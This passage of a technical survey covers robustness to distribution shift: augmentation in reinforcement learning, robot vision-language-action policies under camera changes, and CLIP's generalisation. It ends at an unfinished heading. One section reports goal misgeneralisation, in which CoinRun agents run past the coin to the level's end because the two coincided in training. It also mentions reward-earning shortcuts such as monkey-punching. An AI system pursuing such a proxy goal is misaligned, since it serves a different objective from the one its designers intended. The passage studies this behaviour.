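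| Game | No augmentation | Crop | Colour cutout | Colour jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 4.3 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| StarPilot | 20.3 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 20.6 |
| Jumper | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

Cropping helped in two games but not in Jumper, where the difficulty is finding a way through new maps. When Laskin and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun with half of its backgrounds, floors and characters and tested them with the other half, colour jitter and colour cutout now helped more than cropping. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the best augmentation for each of the 16 Procgen games: cropping in nine, colour jitter in three, random convolution (described below) in two, and flipping and rotating in one each. Those choices depend on test scores, which nobody has when preparing an agent for an unknown change.

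Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, used small shifts. Their method, DrQ, adds a border of four pixels by repeating the edge of the screen, then crops back to the original size at a random position. It also changes DQN's learning target, the reward r plus the discounted estimate Q for the next screen, by averaging the second part over two shifted copies, s′₁ and s′₂, of that screen:

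target = r + γ × ½ × [Q(s′₁, a′₁) + Q(s′₂, a′₂)]

Here γ is the discount factor, and a′₁ and a′₂ are the actions the agent would choose on the respective copies. DrQ then pulls the estimates for two shifted copies of the current screen towards this one target.

Training on altered screens assumes that an action has the same value on the altered screen as on the original. This is reasonable for a shift of a few pixels but can be false for other changes. In an example from *rQdia* (2025), an agent is rewarded for moving right, and rotating the image may not preserve that reward.

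DrQ's image shifts apparently help by preventing instability early in training, which is a different benefit from generalisation. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) notes that the camera in these control tasks is fixed relative to the agent, so the network has no shifts to learn to ignore. In one running task, switching the augmentation off after the first 500,000 steps seemed to improve the later version of DrQ slightly, but an agent trained without it from the start made no consistent progress.

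### Random colours and textures

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, altered the look of the screen much more drastically by putting a random convolutional layer in front of the agent's network:

1. Fill a layer of three-by-three-pixel filters with random weights.
2. Pass the screens through it. Colours and textures change, but objects stay where they are.
3. Train the agent on the result, with an added penalty if its internal features differ from those for the unaltered screen.
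4. Draw new random weights and repeat. One time in ten, use the unaltered screens.

When the trained agent plays, it processes ten randomised versions of each screen and averages its decisions.

In the simplest test, agents learned a single CoinRun level with one background and then played it with others. Ordinary PPO's success rate fell from 100% on the training background to 35% on the new ones. Colour jitter raised success on the new backgrounds to 43%, and the random layer raised it to 78%. On a harder test with 500 training levels and entirely new artwork, the random layer reached 59%, compared with 40% for colour cutout.

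The method also reduces reliance on a shortcut in image classification. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. Its accuracy was 40%, worse than guessing, because it had relied on brightness. With the random layer, accuracy rose to 84%.

Random convolution relies on colour and texture being irrelevant to the task, so it should cause trouble for an agent that has to collect gold coins and avoid silver ones of the same shape. Lee and colleagues' agent still did well on this task, but they used a fixed map and note that the agent could tell the coins apart by location. The test therefore doesn't show that the agent could still see the difference in colour. Random convolution is safer when the task is to match a coloured key to a door of the same colour, because the random layer changes both in the same way.

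Strong alterations cause another problem for agents that learn from their own estimates. If recolouring the next screen makes its estimated value jump from 10 to 4, the learning target jumps too, even though nothing in the game has changed. In 2021, Nicklas Hansen, Hao Su and Xiaolong Wang addressed this with a method called SVEA, which computes the target y from the unaltered next screen only. It then trains the estimates for both the original screen s and the altered one s* towards that target:

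loss = ½ × [Q(s, a) − y]² + ½ × [Q(s*, a) − y]²

The network still learns to give altered screens the same value as the originals, but their noise no longer enters the target. Like DrQ, SVEA assumes that altering the screen doesn't change the value of any action.

*Domain randomisation* varies the simulated scene itself instead of the finished image. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues used it to train a network that locates objects on a table. They rendered scenes with random textures, lighting, camera positions and stray objects, and made no attempt at realism. The network had trained on no real photographs, yet it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough to guide a robot's grasp. The hope is that if the simulated scenes vary enough, the real world will look like one more variation. The method requires a simulator, and someone has to guess which properties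 of the real scene will differ.

Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated block-lifting robot. Their agent trained with one set of visuals and scored 357 on new ones, while a PPO agent trained on 25 combinations of table and block colours scored 169. But domain randomisation typically uses many more than 25 combinations, so this is weak evidence against randomising at a larger scale.

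### Changing one visual factor at a time

When a Procgen agent fails on a new level, the cause could be the layout, the artwork or both. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) isolated visual causes with a platform game whose physics and rewards never change. They made 34 pairs of training and test settings, with the two settings in each pair differing in one visual factor, and trained ten PPO agents for each pair. An agent succeeds if it gets nearly to the end of the course within the time limit.

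| What changes | Pairs | Success with training visuals (%) | Success with changed visuals (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters (brightness, hue, noise and others) | 9 | 83 | 11 | 87 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 82 | 16 | 81 |
| Colour of the platforms | 1 | 86 | 32 | 63 |
| Background | 10 | 90 | 42 | 53 |
| Distracting figures and shapes | 6 | 81 | 56 | 31 |
| The agent's own appearance | 5 | 76 | 60 | 21 |

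Filters and lighting reduced performance the most on average, and changing the agent's own figure reduced it the least. An agent that ignores the screen and always jumps to the right succeeds 59% of the time, although it loses many points for needless jumps. Under filters, the trained agents did far worse than that.

The background average combines results ranging from near-total failure to no loss, depending mostly on which backgrounds the agents saw in training. Agents trained on a plain black background lost 99% of their successes when it became purple, lime or indigo. Agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 19% on the same new colours. Agents trained with one picture as the background lost about 10% on a different picture, and those trained with three lost nothing. These results suggest that training on a few varied examples can be enough when the later change is of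 the same kind.

The order of the factors is less certain. Cherepanov and colleagues picked the 34 pairs after a trial run with the same type of agent, and warn that the order may differ for other agents. They also recorded each agent's best result during training, separately for each setting, which somewhat inflates the scores.

Cherepanov and colleagues tried several of the remedies above on the eight hardest pairs. Colour cutout helped on seven. It raised success from 4% to 23% on the pair that added four lights, but success was still only 3% after a strong shift in hue. On the eighth pair, which recoloured the platforms, success fell from 32% to 4%. RAD with cropping, DrQ and SVEA did not learn the game even with the training visuals. Cherepanov and colleagues suspect that shifting the image destroys the exact positions an agent needs to time its jumps. The comparison between cropping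 and colour cutout supports this, since both used PPO. DrQ and SVEA use a different learning algorithm, which could have failed for other reasons.

### Playing well for the wrong goal

An agent that scores poorly after a change may have lost the ability to play, or it may still play well but be pursuing a different goal. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues distinguished these two cases using CoinRun. The coin is always at the far right, so getting the coin and running to the end earn the same reward in every level, however many the generator makes.

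Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. If an agent instead dies or gets stuck, its abilities have failed to generalise. Both failures score zero, so telling them apart requires a record of where each failed attempt ended.

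This is a clearer example than the monkey-punching in Kangaroo. Punching monkeys did earn points, whereas running to the end in CoinRun only coincided with the reward.

Training on thousands of levels with different obstacles and backgrounds gave the agents no incentive to pursue the coin rather than the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made them much more likely to collect it, but the designers first had to realise that the coin's position was a cue.

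## Robot policies when the camera moves

In most robot training data, the camera is fixed in place. A network can come to rely on the camera's position, just as it can rely on the coin always being at the end of a CoinRun level, and this reliance goes unnoticed until the camera moves.

### From camera images to arm movements

A robot's *policy* is the network that chooses its movements. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Engineers make a VLA by training a model that has already learned from images and text to imitate demonstrations of a robot arm doing various tasks. At each step the model receives a picture from a fixed camera overlooking the scene, often a second picture from a camera on the robot's wrist, the arm's current pose, and an instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup". It outputs a short series of movements. Each movement is usually seven numbers: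 three for moving the gripper, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing it. The robot carries out some of these movements, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

The movements are relative to the robot's base, but the pictures show the scene relative to the camera. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, describe the missing link as a rotation R and a displacement τ. If p_c is a point's position relative to the camera and p_b its position relative to the base, then

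p_b = R × p_c + τ

A policy that takes only 2D images as input receives neither R nor τ. With a single fixed training camera, both are constant, so the network can encode them in its weights. Moving the camera 15° around the scene changes R without updating the weights. A 20 cm movement based on the old R would then end about 5 cm off target (2 × 20 × sin 7.5°).

Actual errors are less regular, partly because the policy also gets information from a wrist camera and the arm's pose. *HOMEWARD* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found in simulation that the first movement planned after a camera shift was off by only 1° to 4° in direction, but by 17% to 28% in length.

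### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on altered versions of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 tasks. Each version changed one of seven things: the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, the image quality (with blur or fog, for example) or the layout of the objects. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the models.

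| Model | Original | Camera changed | Starting pose changed | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-Fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 67.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 80.0 |

Changing the camera or the starting pose generally reduced performance the most. Some of the camera changes were large, although Fei and colleagues call their changes modest. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, shifted it 15° to 75° around the scene, or turned it in place by 2° to 10°.

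The figure for π0 is also misleading because the software released with the benchmark adds stray text to the instructions. Lyu and colleagues found that it builds each instruction from a file name, which leaves in text such as "view 0 0 100 2 352 initstate 0". With this text, they measured 14.8% for π0 on the benchmark's camera tasks, close to the published result. With the plain instruction, π0 scored 68.0%, so most of its apparent drop came from the stray text. OpenVLA-OFT was much less affected, rising from 58.2% to 62.5%. Even with plain instructions, π0's success rate on LIBERO's long tasks fell from 84% at the training viewpoint to 45% at changed ones.

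### Memorised positions

To find out what the policies relied on, Fei and colleagues removed or altered one source of information at a time.

The first test replaced the camera images with black frames. With every camera blacked out, success fell to nearly zero. With only the scene camera blacked out, three models still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time, so the wrist camera alone is enough for many tasks. Moving the scene camera doesn't change the wrist view, which helps to explain why OpenVLA-OFT did so much better after such a move than the version without a wrist camera.

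Fei and colleagues then tested two kinds of layout change separately. Adding unfamiliar objects hardly affected five of the models, but moving the target object lowered success sharply. They conclude that the models had learned the target's usual position rather than how to recognise it.

Changing the instructions gave similar results. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as with the original one on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, but much worse on long tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object. If a scene always has the same target in training, the policy can learn to ignore the instruction.

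Two of Fei and colleagues' broader claims are too strong. They write that some models replay a memorised path without visual feedback, but such a policy would have kept working through the blackout. A policy that uses the picture could also fail when the target moves if it has seen the target in only a few places. They also write that almost all the models ignore language, but a few stray words and numbers lowered π0's score by more than 50 percentage points.

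Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes applied together, with 2,000 trials for each pair. Success was consistently lower than it would have been if the two effects were independent. Abbas and Deny's product rule for turned and resized objects would therefore overestimate success in these tests.

### Training on more viewpoints

Fei and colleagues also tried a form of domain randomisation as a remedy. They replayed the original demonstrations in altered simulated scenes, kept the roughly 20,000 that still succeeded, and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% on the camera tasks and from 67.9% to 79.5% over all seven kinds of change.

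Success on altered starting poses, which were absent from the training data, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The camera result is also close to an in-distribution test, because the training and test viewpoints differed by only 5°. Lyu and colleagues later tried the retrained model on other camera changes, including changes of lens and a camera that drifted during the task, and it beat the original model on all of them. Its success rate on long tasks with wide camera movements was still only 68%, though that was double the original model's 34%.

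Training a robot policy on new viewpoints for one task may not help it with other tasks. In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5, the successor to π0, on extra viewpoints for just one of ten long tasks. It then did worse from new viewpoints on the other nine. Even with extra viewpoints for all ten, its success from the original viewpoint declined as training went on.

### Restoring the training view

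Heo and colleagues' own remedy is to change the policy's input rather than the policy itself, as Gamrian and Goldberg did with Breakout. A separate network takes the pictures from the moved camera and renders the scene as the training camera would have shown it. This requires the exact positions and orientations of both cameras, and rendering two views takes about 37 milliseconds.

In simulation, Heo and colleagues moved the scene camera by up to 15 cm and 60°. Their method raised π0.5's average success from 69.9% to 94.5%, compared with 87.2% for a version of π0.5 trained on extra viewpoints. But the drawing network first needed training on simulated scenes, without which it lowered success on long tasks from 49% to 33%.

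Lyu and colleagues' method, HOMEWARD, does not need to know where the moved camera is, and trains nothing:

1. An existing 3D network compares the first picture from the moved camera with one from the training camera, and estimates how the camera has moved.
2. For each new picture, it estimates how far away every pixel is.
3. The program moves each pixel to where it would appear in the training view and fills gaps from the old picture.
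4. It draws the robot's arm on top, using a 3D model of the robot and the measured angles of its joints.

The last step, redrawing the arm, is essential. The arm is thin, shiny and moving, so the 3D network tends to render it in broken pieces. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 79.7% with no correction, 72.8% with the correction but without the redrawn arm, and 91.4% with the arm redrawn.

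On the benchmark's 1,599 camera tasks, HOMEWARD raised π0.5 from 76.5% to 95.1%. AnyCamVLA reached 85.1%, even though it was given the true camera positions. AnyCamVLA did better on long tasks with the widest camera movements, at 84% against HOMEWARD's 69%, because HOMEWARD's estimate of the camera's position became less accurate.

### Changing what the policy learns

The system Li, Jiang and colleagues built, CamVLA, predicts movements relative to the camera, where "left" in the picture is always "left" in the movement. A second output estimates the camera's position and angle from the picture, and fixed geometry converts the movement into the robot's own coordinates. Since a movement is the difference between two positions, the displacement τ cancels out:

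Δp_b = (R × p_c′ + τ) − (R × p_c + τ) = R × Δp_c

Here p_c and p_c′ are the gripper's positions before and after the movement. Only errors in the estimated rotation affect the robot.

Li, Jiang and colleagues trained policies on simulated viewpoints 15° apart and tested them on viewpoints in between. The new design, CamVLA, raised π0's average success from 33.2% to 51.4%, mainly by making it easier to learn from many cameras at once. Most of the gain was not specific to new viewpoints, since plain π0 lost 3.3 points and CamVLA lost 3.0 compared with the better of the two neighbouring training viewpoints.

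Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, instead train the policy to act the same way whichever camera it uses. π0.5 starts with random numbers and changes them step by step into a movement, and its network predicts the direction of each change. Huang and colleagues show it two pictures of the same moment and use the loss

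½ × (‖v₀ − u‖² + ‖v₁ − u‖²) + λ × ‖v₁ − v₀‖²

where v₀ and v₁ are the predictions from the usual and the moved camera, u is the correct direction, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for disagreement. The penalty raised success on LIBERO-Plus's camera tasks from 79.8% to 87.2% with the same training pictures. When they applied it to pictures of unrelated moments, success fell to 25.8%, so the benefit depends on correct pairing. They removed the wrist camera throughout, which makes these scores hard to compare with others on the benchmark.

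In a further test, they left part of the range of camera positions out of training. The penalty still helped when the camera was further round the scene, further away or turned more than in training. It lowered success when the camera was at a height not used in training, and in this test it also lowered success from the usual viewpoint.

The smallest change comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*. The part of π0.5 that processes images turns each picture into a set of lists, each with 2,048 numbers. Li, Zhang and colleagues multiply and shift these numbers:

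new value = (1 + γ) × old value + β

Each of the 2,048 entries in the list has its own γ and β, so there are 4,096 values to learn. Training them on one demonstration per task raised the success rate at new viewpoints from 48.5% to 87.1%. Adjusting the image-processing layers with 4.7 million extra weights gave 90.8%, about the same as the 90.3% from a standard method that adjusts the model with 467 million.

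They conclude that a camera change mainly disrupts how the model represents the scene and leaves its ability to control the arm largely intact. Lyu and colleagues' results support this. When they restored the training view using the simulator's exact depths and left the policy unchanged, OpenVLA-OFT's success on long tasks rose from 35% to 76%, still below the 91% it achieved with the real training view.

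These remedies make different demands:

| Remedy | What it needs in advance | What it needs after the camera moves |
|---|---|---|
| Varied camera data | Demonstrations from many viewpoints; retraining | Nothing |
| AnyCamVLA | A network that can redraw this kind of scene | The positions of both cameras |
| HOMEWARD | A picture from the training camera, its position, and a 3D model of the robot | Nothing |
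| CamVLA | Demonstrations from several cameras at known positions; retraining | Nothing |
| Same action across views | Pictures of the same moments from different cameras; retraining | Nothing |
| One-demonstration correction | Nothing | A new demonstration of each task; brief training |

A laboratory with one camera and a trained policy can use AnyCamVLA, HOMEWARD or the one-demonstration correction. The other methods require new training data, and Huang and colleagues' method needs more than ordinary single-camera recordings.

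### The newest benchmark scores

Several papers from autumn 2026 report results on LIBERO-Plus, including *ΔWAM* (2026), *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), *JevVLA* (2026), *RoboSeed* (2026) and *Leap-VLA* (2026). The figures are success rates in percent.

| System | All seven kinds of change | Camera changes |
|---|---|---|
| *ΔWAM* | 87.8 | 60.9 |
| *MachEmbodied-U0* | 82.5 | 70.2 |
| *JevVLA* | 80.2 | 76.3 |
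| *RoboSeed* | 80.0 | 65.7 |
| *Leap-VLA* | 69.2 | 77.2 |

The system with the highest total score has the lowest camera score, so the total poorly predicts how a policy will cope with a moved camera. Scores on the original tasks, where MachEmbodied-U0 succeeds 99.0% of the time, are even less informative.

Methods designed to handle camera changes do much better. π0.5 with HOMEWARD reached 95.1%, and Fei and colleagues' retrained model reached 95.7% when Lyu and colleagues ran it with plain instructions. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 101 failures on the 1,599 camera tasks in one run, a success rate of about 94%. Many of the failures came at the widest camera angles, even when the system had estimated the camera's position accurately.

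### Tests on real robots

All the results described so far come from simulators, where researchers can easily move a camera thousands of times. Tests on real robots are much smaller, and their success rates are generally lower.

Li, Jiang and colleagues trained policies on five household tasks, using 100 demonstrations per task from each of five cameras. They then moved three test cameras round the robot by up to 15°. Each figure is the percentage of 300 trials that succeeded. GR00T N1.7 is another VLA.

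| Camera moved by | π0 | π0 with CamVLA | GR00T | GR00T with CamVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63 | 79 | 65 | 81 |
| 5° | 53 | 68 | 52 | 72 |
| 10° | 39 | 55 | 36 | 53 |
| 15° | 16 | 29 | 15 | 33 |

CamVLA raised the success rate at every angle, but the rate still fell about as steeply, in percentage points, as it did without CamVLA. After a 15° camera move, both versions with CamVLA failed at least two thirds of the time.

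Huang and colleagues trained robot policies on three tasks with three synchronised cameras. The penalty for disagreement raised the number of successes from 48 to 67 out of 90 when the cameras were in three new positions. It made almost no difference from the training positions, where the policies succeeded 80 times without the penalty and 79 times with it. The hardest task was taking headphones off a stand, which still failed in 16 of 30 trials from new positions, mostly because the gripper was slightly misaligned with the thin headband.

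Heo and colleagues replaced one of two camera views with a view from a different position and ran each of four tasks ten times. Without correction, the policy usually reached the right area but grasped or placed the object inaccurately. When a network redrew the new view as if from the training position, the policy did about as well as it had with the original view. The network needed no extra training for this experiment because it had originally been trained on real indoor videos.

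None of these real-robot tests involved moving a wrist camera, which may reduce success more than moving a scene camera. In Heo and colleagues' simulations of long tasks, π0.5 succeeded 49% of the time on average when the scene camera moved and 29% when the wrist camera moved.

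## Broader training data and training across several domains

Adding camera viewpoints to a robot's training data helps most when the new viewpoints resemble the ones it encounters later. Companies that train large image models go much further, collecting hundreds of millions of varied pictures from the web. These models do far better on many tests designed to be out of distribution. The varied data may have taught them to generalise, or it may include pictures like the ones in the tests.

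### Accuracy on the line

A better classifier tends to score higher on every test set, so a high score on shifted images does not by itself show robustness. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One test used ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected using ImageNet's original procedure. On a graph of ImageNet-V2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the 78 models with ordinary training lie almost exactly on a straight line. All of them are less accurate on the new photographs, by an amount that can be predicted from their ImageNet accuracy.

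The line is straight when the axes show the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, log(p / (1 − p)), instead of the accuracy p. Taori and colleagues define a model's *effective robustness* as its height above the line:

ρ = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the standard test)

Here β is the accuracy the line predicts. Suppose a shift halves the odds of a correct answer for ordinary models. A model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or 66.7%. A model with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which become 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. If model A falls from 80% to 75% and model B from 90% to 76%, B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but A's effective robustness is 75 − 66.7 = 8.3 points and B's is 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points.

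By this measure, most robustness methods of the time did little for unaltered photographs. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. More training data was the main exception, but the gains were small and uneven. EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the line. A ResNet-101 trained on the same images was slightly below the line. Taori and colleagues also trained models on random fractions of ImageNet. These models were less accurate but stayed on the line, so the number of images alone does not explain the gains.

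In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models and found similar lines for many other shifts. On four alternative test sets for CIFAR-10's classes, the line accounted for at least 99% of the variation between models. Older methods such as random forests lay on the same line as deep networks. Longer training, different settings or more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it.

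They also found exceptions. In one task, models had to detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. The line also fit poorly for CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, where it explained only 44% of the variation.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory that covers the noise. Imagine two classes as two clouds of points, each equally spread out in all directions. The accuracy of a linear classifier depends on the distance between the clouds along the direction it uses, relative to their spread. If a shift multiplies the distance by α and the spread by γ, then

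Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(standard accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations (95% becomes 1.64). If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5%, and one with 99% accuracy falls to 94.8%. All classifiers are on one line because the shift affects every direction equally. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others. Noise of equal strength in all directions therefore does most harm to classifiers that rely on directions with little natural variation. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, the line explained 93% of the differences.

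Pretraining on a different, broader dataset sometimes changes the linear trend between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Pretraining on ImageNet did this for wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in new locations, but not for satellite photographs from later years. Miller and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that ImageNet's varied viewpoints prepare a network for new camera positions, which would not help with satellite photographs because they are always taken from directly overhead.

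### CLIP

The first models to score far above the line were trained on images paired with text from the web. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021 and trained on 400 million such pairs. OpenAI's *CLIP* describes the training task as picking out the text that came with a given image from 32,768 randomly chosen texts.

One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for each text. A similarity score s_ij measures how well the list for image i matches the list for text j. The loss for image i is

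−log [exp(s_ii) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_iN))]

where N is the number of texts. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right text. If a photograph of a dog scores 3 with its own caption and 1 and 0 with two others, this probability is 84% and the loss is 0.17. If all three scores were equal, the loss would be 1.10. Training on this *contrastive* loss, which also runs in the other direction from texts to images, pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

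CLIP can classify images without labelled examples of the classes. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the text that best matches the image. OpenAI compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet. The figures are percentages.

| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary photographs | 76.2 | 76.2 |
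| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, same procedure | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in random poses and rooms | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7 | 77.1 |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because a close relative of ResNet-101 misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found that, for models better than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Three of the test sets also use only 113 or 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which makes them easier in one respect and helps explain why CLIP scored higher on renditions than on photographs. Even so, the gains on ObjectNet and the sketches are far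 larger than any that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNet-V2.

However, CLIP recognised only 88% of handwritten digits, compared with 99.75% for people, and OpenAI concluded that it generalises poorly to images its training data do not cover. An open version, OpenCLIP, is also sensitive to one-pixel shifts.

### Images, captions or training method

CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in several ways, so it was unclear which difference had made it robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes: the number of training images, their variety, the use of text in training, the wording of the class descriptions, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, since models trained on random subsets of the data stay on the same line relating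 in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy.

To test the role of text in robustness, they found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They then trained one set of models on these captions with CLIP's method and another on the usual class labels, using the same images for both. The two sets showed roughly the same relation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

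In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues removed most of the text from a set of 15 million captioned Flickr images, on which CLIP's method does produce robust models. They first trained a network on the images alone to match altered copies of the same picture. They then labelled 1.7 million of the images by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, and trained the network to predict those labels. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million image-caption pairs scored 37.9% and 19.9%, with similar effective robustness.

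The last two candidates also failed to explain the robustness. Varying the class descriptions in over a hundred ways improved effective robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would have. Other contrastive methods gave little or no robustness when trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes almost entirely from the more varied training images, and that captions help mainly by making such images easy to collect without labelling.

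The models in these experiments were much weaker than OpenAI's full-size CLIP, so applying the conclusion to CLIP takes some extrapolation. The experiments also do not show which property of the images matters. Variety could improve what a network learns in general, or a varied collection could simply be more likely to include images like those in the test set.

### Removing images that resemble the test

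Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP does well on out-of-distribution test sets because its training data contains similar images. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images used to train OpenCLIP. About 3% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. The accuracy of a CLIP model trained on LAION rose from 35% on the sketches with the least similar matches there to as much as 69% on duplicates.

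That correlation might only mean that commonly copied sketches are easy to recognise. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again:

1. For each test image, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, using CLIP's own features to measure similarity.
2. Remove every LAION picture that is more similar to the test image than that.
3. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on the rest.

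The initial training set combined half of LAION with ImageNet's training set, for a total of 201 million images. The matching procedure for ImageNet-Sketch removed 8.3 million of them and lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score only about 14% on the sketches, so the removed images account for roughly 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage. On ObjectNet, the same procedure lowered accuracy only from 44.0% to 43.7%.

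Even if a sketch of a dog was removed from the training data, sketches of cats and horses remained. CLIP could have combined what it learned from photographs of dogs with what it learned from sketches of other animals, much as Madan and colleagues' networks handled new pairings of cars and viewpoints. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that at least 6.4% of the pictures in the earlier study's most heavily pruned dataset, about 12 million, were still renditions.

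This time they removed the whole style from the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether fine surface texture was visible, and trained classifiers on some of these labels to sort the remaining images. They kept only the 57 million images that the classifier was very sure were natural. A CLIP model trained on these was noticeably worse at recognising renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web data merely creates an illusion of out-of-distribution generalisation.

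The two results are consistent for artistic style. CLIP needs few close copies of the test pictures, but it needs pictures in the same general style. "Illusion" is still too strong a word, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that training on either photographs or renditions gives some ability to recognise the other. Their experiment did not test pose or viewpoint, where the ObjectNet result suggests that close matches matter little.

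### Distortions that are rare on the web

Another way to test web-trained models is to create images unlike those they are likely to have seen. Noise, blur and JPEG damage are no longer suitable because they are common in online pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) instead applies six specially designed artificial distortions, each at five strengths, to photographs from 16 broad categories. The table shows the accuracy of a large vision transformer trained on LAION and ImageNet, before and after extra training on the distortions. Before the extra training, its accuracy on undistorted photographs was 99.8%.

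| Distortion | What it does | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | Covers the object with patches of other images | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic | Rebuilds the picture from small pictures of similar colour | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as bent vertical strokes | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | Overlays squares, circles and stars | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Glitch | Displaces strips of the image and shifts the colours | 69.8 | 96.8 |
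| Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2 | 97.8 |

The improvement shows that the distorted pictures still contain much usable information, but people also find them hard. In a laboratory, Li and colleagues showed 19 people each picture for 2.5 seconds, then compared the best person with the best of 58 models for each distortion and strength. The two were about equal on mosaics, glitches and all but the strongest vertical lines, where people did better. The best model was far ahead on the other three distortions. In 2018, people were well ahead of networks on most distortions. Google's Gemini 1.5 models also came close to human accuracy on rotated objects.

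Picking the best of 58 models separately for each condition favours the models, since nobody can choose a model that way in practice. It is also hard to prove that the distortions are new to the models. Li and colleagues argue this partly because models do worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, but a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. They also used CLIP's features to measure how far each set of pictures is from LAION's, and the distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. If the distortions are indeed rare on the web, models trained on broad data have gained some robustness that familiarity cannot explain. The models' mistakes do not closely match people's, with error consistencies between 0 and 0.4, so the models probably rely on different cues.

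### Several labelled domains

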